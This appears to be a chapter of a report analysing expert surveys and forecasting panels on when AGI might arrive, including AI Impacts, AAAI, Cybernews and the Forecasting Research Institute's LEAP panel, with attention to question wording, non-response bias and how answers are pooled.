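The formula for combining the two possibilities takes a probability that existing techniques suffice, a spread of dates if they do, and another spread if they don't. Trends help with the dates, but people have to judge the rest. The simplest way to collect their judgements is a one-off survey, in which many researchers answer the same questions without consulting each other. The result can depend more on who answers and how the questions are worded than on how many people take part.

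### Asking whether existing techniques suffice

The most quoted survey on this question is the one AAAI ran alongside its March 2025 panel report. It asked about "scaling up current approaches", as quoted in The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025). According to TechSpot, 76% of the 475 respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

That wording tests the scaling claim, not the sufficiency claim, because it doesn't mention combining techniques. Someone who thinks a language model needs a symbolic reasoning program attached to it would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who thinks nobody has invented the necessary method. Anyone who believes a breakthrough is needed should have chosen one of those two answers, so at most 76% of respondents believe this, and the real share could be much smaller.

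Another question in the survey suggests it is smaller. The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic. If the same people answered both questions, at least 36% of them doubted scaling and expected a large symbolic component. Symbolic methods are older than deep learning, so many of these people may believe a combination of existing techniques would work.

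Press coverage made the result harder to interpret. TechSpot said the question was about adding computing power and data to current models. IBM's *Beyond big models* reported that most respondents thought deep learning alone wasn't enough. These claims differ because reasoning models, for example, go beyond adding power and data to an old model but are still deep learning. Reasoning models were also about six months old at the time, and respondents had to guess whether they counted as a "current approach".

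Cybernews, an online publication, asked a better question in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of 103 researchers thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. For superintelligence, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

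A sample of 103 is small. If Cybernews had drawn it at random, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.524 and n = 103, the margin of error is 9.6 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 62%. The survey therefore can't show whether most researchers believe a breakthrough is needed. The formula also accounts only for chance in drawing a random sample, not for the possibility that the people Cybernews reached, or those who chose to reply, think differently from other researchers. Participants needed only to have published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints, which don't require peer review.

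Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Judging by the percentages, 23 people thought AGI already existed, but only 20 thought current methods were enough to reach it. If AGI exists, someone built it with existing methods, so at least three of the 23 contradicted themselves or understood the question differently. They may have meant that AGI had needed a breakthrough that somebody had since made.

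Some respondents thought AGI required a breakthrough but still gave an early date for it, as Hassabis does. Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought a breakthrough was needed, so at least 19 must have said both.

The answer "might" is hard to convert into a probability. Suppose respondents who said current methods were enough would put the chance of that at 90%, and those who said a breakthrough was needed would put it at 10%. The survey average is then 31% if "might" means 30%, and 42% if it means 70%. Asking for a percentage would have avoided this ambiguity.

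In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked survey respondents which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose several. Nearly half chose cognitive science, the most popular answer. Integrated cognitive architectures (designs such as Soar) and algorithms from computational neuroscience came next, followed by artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. About a third chose methods that were completely unknown at the time.

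This ranking also doesn't measure whether respondents think existing techniques are enough, since someone can expect neural networks to contribute a great deal and still think an idea is missing. But it does show how much the results can depend on which experts are asked. Nearly half of the respondents from AGI conferences chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain's structure into software), while none of those from a list of the most-cited AI researchers did.

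A better survey question would include a dated list of techniques and a limit on computing. For example:

> Suppose developers can use only AI methods published before January 1, 2027, but can scale, tune and combine them. They can use up to 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest training run. What is the probability that they could build a system that meets the attached definition of AGI?

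The survey could then ask for two sets of dates, one assuming such a system is possible and one assuming it isn't. These answers would supply all the inputs to the formula. It would also help to ask whether the reasoning models of 2024 counted as a new method when they appeared, to find out how each respondent uses the term.

### How AI Impacts finds its experts

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI timelines, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It defines an expert as someone who recently published at a leading AI venue, which in 2016 and 2022 meant the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose contact details it could find. A fixed rule prevents organisers from choosing people whose views they like.

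It also selects people for their knowledge of AI research, not their skill at forecasting, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. The survey takes about 15 minutes, so most of the dates are quick guesses by people who know the methods well. They are probably better at judging whether a method is missing than at predicting the year.

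To get more replies, AI Impacts announces its survey in advance, pays respondents $50 and sends many reminders, according to its *FAQ*. In 2022, 8–9% of the people contacted responded to the first invitations, and reminders raised this to about 17%. AI Impacts also tests its questions on volunteers, who explain aloud what they think each one means as they answer it.

The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives each milestone a 50% chance of being reached. The forecasts for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site. The 2016 sample size comes from that survey's original paper.

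| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 response rate leaves out 1,607 invitations that bounced, which AI Impacts reports separately. In 2024 AI Impacts discovered that it had invited some people by mistake, so it removed their replies and analysed the remaining 1,580. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 would understate the response rate, because the 19,874 invitations presumably still include people invited by mistake who never replied.

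Some sources give 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. Both refer to the same forecast, which Grace and colleagues give as 2060 in one place and as 37 years from 2022, or 2059, in another. The difference is probably due to rounding, since AI Impacts ran the survey in the middle of the year. The often-quoted 13-year drop in the forecast between 2022 and 2023 becomes 12 years if the starting point is 2059.

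These dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. It fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that using the median instead would make a large difference.

AI Impacts collected the answers to the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. Most of the reasoning models and agents that people now argue about came out in between. The date of 2042 therefore shows what researchers thought just after o1 appeared, not what they think now.

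The cause of the large shift between 2022 and 2023 is unclear. The wider choice of venues probably wasn't the reason, because the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to everyone else's. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and researchers may have learned something real from it. But their forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a pop song, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later.

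Part of this difference is unsurprising, since researchers expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those forecasts had less room to fall. Still, the wait for HLMI fell by about a third, while a one-year change in a ten-year forecast is only a tenth. Researchers seem to have changed their general expectations more than their views about particular abilities.

### Why two similar questions give such different dates

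Respondents in all four surveys put FAOL much later than HLMI, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. But if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it.

AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so the two groups of respondents were similar, and the cause must be in the questions or in what came before them. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point out two differences.

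First, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone worried about a war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL. But the risk of disruption would have to be very large to explain a gap of several decades.

The second difference seems more important. Before the FAOL question, people estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that would happen. People who answered the HLMI question weren't first asked to think about jobs that are hard to automate.

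Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggested another explanation, that respondents expected society to keep machines out of at least one job. Both questions told people to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so this explanation holds only if some of them missed or ignored the instruction. That is plausible for people hurrying through a survey, since even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

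An experiment could separate these explanations. Half the people who get the HLMI question would first answer the questions about occupations, and half the people who get the FAOL question would skip them. If the occupation questions cause the gap, HLMI dates should be later among people who answered them, and FAOL dates should be earlier among people who skipped them. If the gap stays the same, the cause is probably the wording of the main questions.

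Grace and colleagues also estimated the date a third way, by asking people how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it. Someone who has worked for ten years and thinks the area has covered 40% of the distance would need another 15 years at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for FAOL.

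This is a weak reason to prefer the HLMI date. Reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, so the calculation may be too optimistic. It also assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, but 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, which would make the calculation too pessimistic.

Anyone who quotes one of these dates should therefore say which question the experts were asked. The same survey could support a headline that experts expect AGI in 2042 and another that they expect it in 2098. Both definitions include physical work, so neither date is a direct forecast of AI that can do any job at a computer.

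### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Researchers can ask for a forecast by naming a probability and asking for the year, or by naming a year and asking for the probability. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one form and uses it throughout. In the 2023 survey, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was twice as long with one form as with the other.

| Form of the question | What the respondent fills in | Wait for a 50% chance of HLMI |
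|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | 17 years (2040) |
| Fixed years | Chance within, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years | 34 years (2057) |
| Both combined | | 24 years (2047) |

A consistent person would give the same forecast whether the question asks for a number of years or a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of general intelligence within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years.

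The difference has two possible explanations, neither proven. The fixed-probability form assumes that the chance will eventually reach 90%, so someone who doubts this has to write down an extremely large number of years, though the same person can comfortably write "30%" next to "within 50 years". The years in the fixed-years form may also influence people, since a list of 10, 20 and 50 suggests that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait.

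AI Impacts got a combined date of 2047 partly because it gave each form of the question to half the respondents. If it had used only fixed probabilities, newspapers would have reported 2040. A new survey should use both forms and publish the results separately, so readers can see how much the wording matters.

Comparisons between years are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts used the same two forms of the question each time. The change between 2022 and 2023 is also too large for the wording to explain. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

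A large sample doesn't solve this problem. The 2023 survey gave a narrower confidence interval for the average forecast than the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues stress that this was because more people took part, not because they agreed more. The sampling error in a survey of a thousand people is small compared with the 17-year difference between the forecasts from the two forms of the question.

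### Who doesn't answer

In every AI Impacts survey, most of the people invited didn't reply. This biases the results only if they would have answered differently, but the bias can then be large. Suppose a third of all researchers expect HLMI before 2047, and they are twice as likely as the others to answer the survey. They will make up half the respondents, and the survey's median date will be 2047, even though two thirds of all researchers expect HLMI later.

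Low response rates are normal in surveys like this, but that doesn't rule out bias. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. It also compares its own rate with the 4% of another recent survey of AI researchers.

AI Impacts has tried several ways to limit the bias or detect it:

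- The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people left because they disliked a later question.
- In 2022 AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations on the invitation, and these made no consistent difference to the response rate. It didn't run this as a careful experiment.
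- In 2023 it looked up public information about many of the people who hadn't replied, and compared them with those who had.

The last check did find differences. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI earlier. A representative sample would have included more of them, so this bias probably makes the published forecast date a little too late.

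Analysts can correct for differences like these by giving some answers more weight. An answer from someone with a first degree in Asia would count as about 1.2 answers (1/0.84), and an answer from a woman as about 1.5 (1/0.66). But weighting works only for characteristics that analysts can look up, and they can't look up when a non-respondent expects AGI.

AI Impacts' best argument against serious bias comes from the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce that result by replying in large numbers.

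It doesn't show the same for dates. Researchers who are excited about AI progress may be more willing to take part, whether or not they worry about extinction, and may also expect HLMI sooner. To test this, AI Impacts would have to compare the dates given by people who had and hadn't thought much about timing.

Surveyors can also ask people directly why they declined. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let them explain, but only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two said, among other reasons, that they objected to the likely consequences of such research. Those 12 were unusual in being willing to explain, so their answers don't tell us much about the rest.

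AI Impacts itself suggests a better method, which is to offer some people much more than $50. If a random group were offered $500 and 40% of them replied, their answers would show whether reluctant respondents expect different dates. This would be expensive for the whole list but affordable for a few hundred people. Such a test matters more now that the response rate has fallen from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024.

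### The missing laboratory staff

According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts invites people who publish at certain venues and those companies now publish less there.

These researchers have seen results that outsiders haven't, and many of them may expect AGI earlier. But people who think AGI is close have more reason to join such a company, and employees often own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. A survey that included more of them would probably give earlier dates, but those dates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

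Leaving out laboratory researchers also affects the combined forecast less than people might expect. Suppose a survey has 1,000 respondents, and the organisers add 100 laboratory researchers who are all certain that HLMI will arrive within a few years. The combined chance then reaches 50% when the original group's chance reaches 45%, since 0.45 × 1,000 + 100 is 550, half of 1,100. If the original curve rises slowly, this might make the 50% date a few years earlier. To change the result much more, the organisers would have to give each laboratory researcher's answer several times the weight of another respondent's.

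Reaching these people through personal contacts can also produce an unrepresentative sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the series, found participants through people it already knew and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews help explain how some insiders think, but counting the participants' opinions would not show what most insiders believe.

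It would be better to invite people who published at the usual venues five or six years ago, when the companies were more open, and ask where they work now. This would reach many researchers who have since moved to a laboratory or stopped publishing, but it would miss those who joined more recently. Respondents would need to answer anonymously, because their employers may not want them to give opinions on unreleased work. The organisers could then publish the laboratory researchers' dates next to everyone else's and let readers decide how much weight to give them.

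## From experts' answers to a forecast curve

The single year that newspapers quote from an AI Impacts survey isn't any respondent's answer. AI Impacts calculates it in three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of year and probability, in either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years form.
2. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs, which gives a probability for every year.
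3. It averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* calls the averaged curve "an equal mixture" of the individual ones. The second step is needed because the two halves of the sample answered different questions, and only complete curves can be averaged. But this step adds information that respondents never gave.

### What three answers leave open

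AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, in which the probability of a wait of length *t* is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time. When *k* = 1, the curve is the exponential distribution used earlier for waiting times. The fitting program searches for the *k* and θ that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the three answers.

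*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. If one respondent gave exactly these answers, a gamma curve with *k* = 4 and θ = 27.2 years would come close to them, and a log-normal curve (a bell curve in the logarithm of the wait) would match all three.

| | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | More than 400 years |
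|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Not asked |
| Gamma | 11% | 50% | 93% | 0.03% |
| Log-normal | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.5% |

The two curves are hard to tell apart where the respondent gave answers, but beyond 400 years one gives more than ten times as much probability as the other. Neither curve necessarily matches what the respondent believes, because someone who thinks there is an 8% chance that full automation will never happen could have given the same three answers.

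Asking for probabilities at fixed years can cause a worse problem. In 2023, the median answers to such questions about FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A person who gave those answers didn't say when the chance would reach 50%, so that date depends on which curve is fitted to them. A gamma curve that fits them well (*k* = 2, θ = 94) reaches 50% after 158 years, and a log-normal curve that fits about equally well reaches it after 229, a difference of 71 years.

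This affects the headline forecast less than one might expect, because the average of several hundred curves depends on each curve's percentage in a given year, not on when that curve later crosses 50%. The pooled FAOL forecast in 2023 reached 50% after 93 years, when the gamma curve gives 26% and the log-normal 22%.

### Three ways to pool

Suppose three respondents' waiting times follow exponential curves with medians of 5, 20 and 75 years. Several reasonable ways to combine these curves give different dates. The last column shows the results if the third respondent says 7,500 years instead of 75.

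| Rule | 50% date | With 7,500 instead of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three curves | 17 years | 23 years |
| Take the middle respondent | 20 years | 20 years |
| Average the three medians | 33 years | 2,508 years |

Averaging the curves gives 17 years because by then the three respondents' probabilities are 91%, 45% and 15%, which average 50%. AI Impacts uses this rule. It amounts to picking a respondent at random and believing that person's forecast, so it suits someone who has no idea which expert is right. The more the experts disagree, the more uncertain the result is, as it should be.

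The rule's weakness is that the average barely changes when a forecast near 0% or 100% becomes more extreme. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts in 2024, gives an example. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, while forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, even though the lower forecast has fallen tenfold. An alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which for two forecasts means converting the probabilities to odds, multiplying them and taking the square root. This gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. It makes sense if extreme forecasts reflect real knowledge, but not if they reflect overconfidence. It also breaks down on the survey data, because a single forecast of exactly 0% can make the whole result zero.

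Taking the middle respondent protects the result from outliers. It also gives the same curve whether an analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. But it ignores how far the other respondents are from the middle, so the curve can look too certain. In the example, the middle respondent's curve reaches 10% 3 years from now and 90% after 66 years, while the average curve reaches those levels after about 2 and 134 years.

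Averaging the medians is the easiest rule to explain, and it works well for quantities where people's errors are about as likely to be high as low. Waiting times aren't like that, because they can't be less than zero but have no upper limit. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years.

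Averaging the experts' curves is the best default for the formula that combines the two cases of the sufficiency claim, because its probabilities should allow for any of the experts being right. The median describes a typical expert better, and a survey can publish both.

### How much the choices matter

Adamczewski varied four choices in the analysis, including two about how to fit individual curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match three answers exactly. He replaced it with his own proprietary curves, which always can, and also tried other standard families, such as the Weibull distribution. Neither change affected the pooled forecast much.

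He then changed the loss function, the formula that measures how badly a curve misses the answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%, which almost eliminates the possibility of a longer wait. Squared error treats this like any other miss of ten percentage points, such as 60% instead of 50%. He preferred log loss, which for an answer *p* and a fitted value *q* is

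−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The error at 90% raises the log loss above its minimum by about 26 times as much as the error at 50% does. Squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. Log loss avoided the worst of them, but the pooled curve hardly changed. He wrote that he didn't fully understand why bad individual fits had so little effect on the curve, though most fits were acceptable.

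The other two choices, taking the median of the curves instead of their mean and combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, mattered much more.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The original survey paper gives 2116, not 2110, for the 50% date for FAOL.

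Combining the questions accounts for most of the change in the central date. When he kept the questions separate, his method gave 50% dates very similar to the original ones. Using the median mainly affects the spread. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the original forecasts. An average of the two sets of curves would have to lie between them, so the earlier date must come from using the median.

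This is a reason for caution about Adamczewski's headline result, which looks more certain than the original HLMI forecast even though it includes people who disagree more. He himself rated his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and said he chose it for convenience.

He had better reasons for combining the questions. HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time, and publishing them separately lets people choose the date they like. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both milestones, and 13 gave neither. The original analysis also combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though those differ substantially too.

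Still, 2073 combines the answers to two questions and isn't a forecast anyone made for either. It also gives the questions equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered the one about HLMI. The combined date shows why 2047 shouldn't be quoted alone, but the separate results are a better starting point for a reader with a particular definition in mind.

### Reading the spread

The 50% date shows little about how much experts agree. If all three people in the example had given a median of 20 years, the pooled 50% date would be 20 years, close to the divided group's 17. But the chance of arrival within five years would be 16% instead of 23%, and the chance of a wait of more than a century would be 3% instead of 14%. Decisions often depend on these probabilities. A government that needs ten years to prepare should care more about the early part of the curve than about its midpoint,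 and the forecast for HLMI by Grace and colleagues had a 10% date of 2027 and a 50% date of 2047.

The experts disagree widely. In the combined analysis, the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the responses, runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. This means a quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

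For FAOL alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so a pooled probability of about 50% describes a view few respondents hold.

The survey didn't ask whether existing techniques suffice, so these clusters don't necessarily reflect disagreement about that. The form of the question may explain part of the split. Respondents asked to name years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, while those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of only 10% within 50 years. Some of the apparent disagreement would probably disappear if all the experts answered in the same form, so the interquartile range overstates how much their opinions differ.

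Many respondents may not realise how divided the field is. Of the 671 who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", according to Grace and colleagues.

Charts of the survey can also hide how much the experts disagree. The shaded band around the average curve in the survey paper shows only the sampling error in that average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart. A chart in the preprint has a bar for each milestone, running from the year the pooled forecast reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. These bars show how uncertain the pooled forecast is, but they don't separate each person's own doubt from disagreement between people.

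### Common mistakes in reporting a single date

Several mistakes turn up repeatedly, in research papers as well as the press:

- A report treats the 50% date as the year in which experts expect AGI to arrive. By the forecast's own numbers, it is as likely to come later as to have come by then, and the wait could be much longer.
- A report confuses a probability with a share of experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an AI Impacts result by writing that "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026". The 10% appears to be the probability in the pooled forecast, not the proportion of experts who chose 2026. The year 2061 comes from the average of the fitted curves, so it isn't the median expert's answer either.
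- A report says that respondents named the year themselves. Portfolio writes that they had to estimate when the probability of HLMI would reach 50%, but AI Impacts asks only half of its respondents for years.
- A report counts the passage of time as a change of opinion. Portfolio notes that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey, a drop of 27 years. Eight of those years had simply gone by, and the forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042.
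- A report reads meaning into a very small change. Grace and colleagues explain that minor changes to their code and data cleaning moved the 2022 date for HLMI from 2059 to 2060, so rounding isn't the reason that both figures are in circulation. The whole change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, was no bigger than that.

Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of one. In his summary, experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. For HLMI alone, with the original method, the corresponding years are 2031 and 2110. Giving both years prevents most of these mistakes because a range of 79 years is hard to mistake for a prediction that something will happen in 2047.

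## Panels, tournaments and public forecasting platforms

People who answer an AI Impacts survey never see each other's reasons, and they earn the same whether or not their forecasts are right. Such a survey is still the cheapest way to find out what a large field thinks. Researchers who want more considered forecasts can let experts respond to each other's reasons, question the same people repeatedly, or pay for accuracy, but each of these takes more time and money.

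### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions with little hard data:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers, and the organisers repeat the process until the answers stop changing much.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group by reputation, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a recent example, in which MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts still disagreed about which risks concerned them most. When they named their top three, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

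Convergence isn't evidence that the answers are accurate, because some people move towards the group's average just because it is the average. Organisers can check for this by asking everyone who changes an answer which argument persuaded them.

The Delphi method is well suited to estimating the probability that existing techniques are enough for AGI, though it is a poor way to estimate when AGI will arrive. No event in the next year or two is likely to settle whether existing techniques are enough, so organisers can't pay people for being right about it. The relevant knowledge is also spread across specialists, and an expert on continual learning may know little about world models. Three rounds with 30 well-chosen specialists would be affordable and would bring that knowledge together.

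### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly for at least three years. It recruited 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

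Like AI Impacts, the panel has trouble reaching laboratory staff. Of the 1,640 industry people on the institute's list, 57 took part (3%), compared with 96 of the 881 policy researchers (11%). Only about 20 panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The four groups gave similar forecasts in the first three waves. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This suggests that recruiting more people from industry in general wouldn't change the results much, but about 20 people are too few to show what staff at the leading laboratories think.

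Each monthly wave has a theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, on the possible benefits of AI, which followed a wave on major risks. Panelists get background data for each question and explain their forecasts. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Participants wrote a total of 1.7 million words of explanation, so readers can see why forecasts differ.

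The institute also ties pay to accuracy, using a scoring rule under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. This works only for questions that events settle fairly soon, since a panelist's forecast for 2050 won't affect this year's pay. The institute therefore asks near-term questions too, to find out whose judgement deserves more weight. In early results, benchmark scores rose faster than most of the panel had expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

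The main advantage of a panel is that the same people answer each time, so it can show how individual forecasts change as well as the average. Separate surveys, such as those by AI Impacts, show only the change in the overall forecast, and part of that change may come from different people replying. LEAP asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

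A standing panel is worth its cost to someone who has to follow opinion for years, such as a government that revises its plans annually. A carefully worded survey is better value for someone who needs only a single forecast.

### The panel's forecast for AGI

In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

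The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if agreement comes before 2100 at all. The overall chance by year *t* is

P(by t) = P(before 2100) × P(by t, if before 2100)

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the date should be near 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. A headline that experts give even odds of AGI by 2050 would therefore be about seven years too early.

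These overall figures are only approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of two separate sets of answers. The same person may not be in the middle of both. Suppose there were only three panelists:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **20%** |

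Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own overall forecasts is 20%. If the panelists who were most confident about AGI before 2100 also expected it soonest, multiplying the medians would give the right answer. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

Even allowing for this, the panel's date is surprisingly late. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, about 15 years before the panel's date, even though HLMI should be harder to achieve. HLMI includes physical work and has a stricter limit on cost.

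The difference could have several causes. LEAP's definition covers every desk-based occupation, and AI Impacts also got much later dates when it asked about occupations instead of tasks. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, and the institute publishes medians instead of averaging curves. Panelists may also expect a delay between AGI arriving and a majority agreeing that it has.

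In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The experts' date for this milestone is about 20 years before their conditional date for AGI, which bears on the trend argument. They evidently don't think that a system able to do a day's programming is close to being able to do all other desk jobs.

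Panelists also forecast which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Those forecasts would be better evidence than the dates of whether panelists think existing techniques are missing something, but the institute's summary post gives only the dates.

### Letting later opinion settle the question

The institute uses a vote because no measurement can show that AGI exists. Even with a detailed definition, someone has to judge whether a system meets it. The panel's later opinion gives such questions a definite answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) applies the same method to the abilities AI is said to lack. The institute had collected panelists' views of AI's cognitive limitations, then asked what share of the panel would consider each common answer a serious limitation in 2030.

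This makes each answer a forecast of opinion as well as technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks the other panelists will take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. Judging by the arguments over GPT-6 Astra, standards for AGI may also rise as AI improves. It is unclear who will be on the panel in 2050, since the institute has committed to only three years of surveys. If pay depends on the result, panelists have a small incentive to vote for whatever they predicted.

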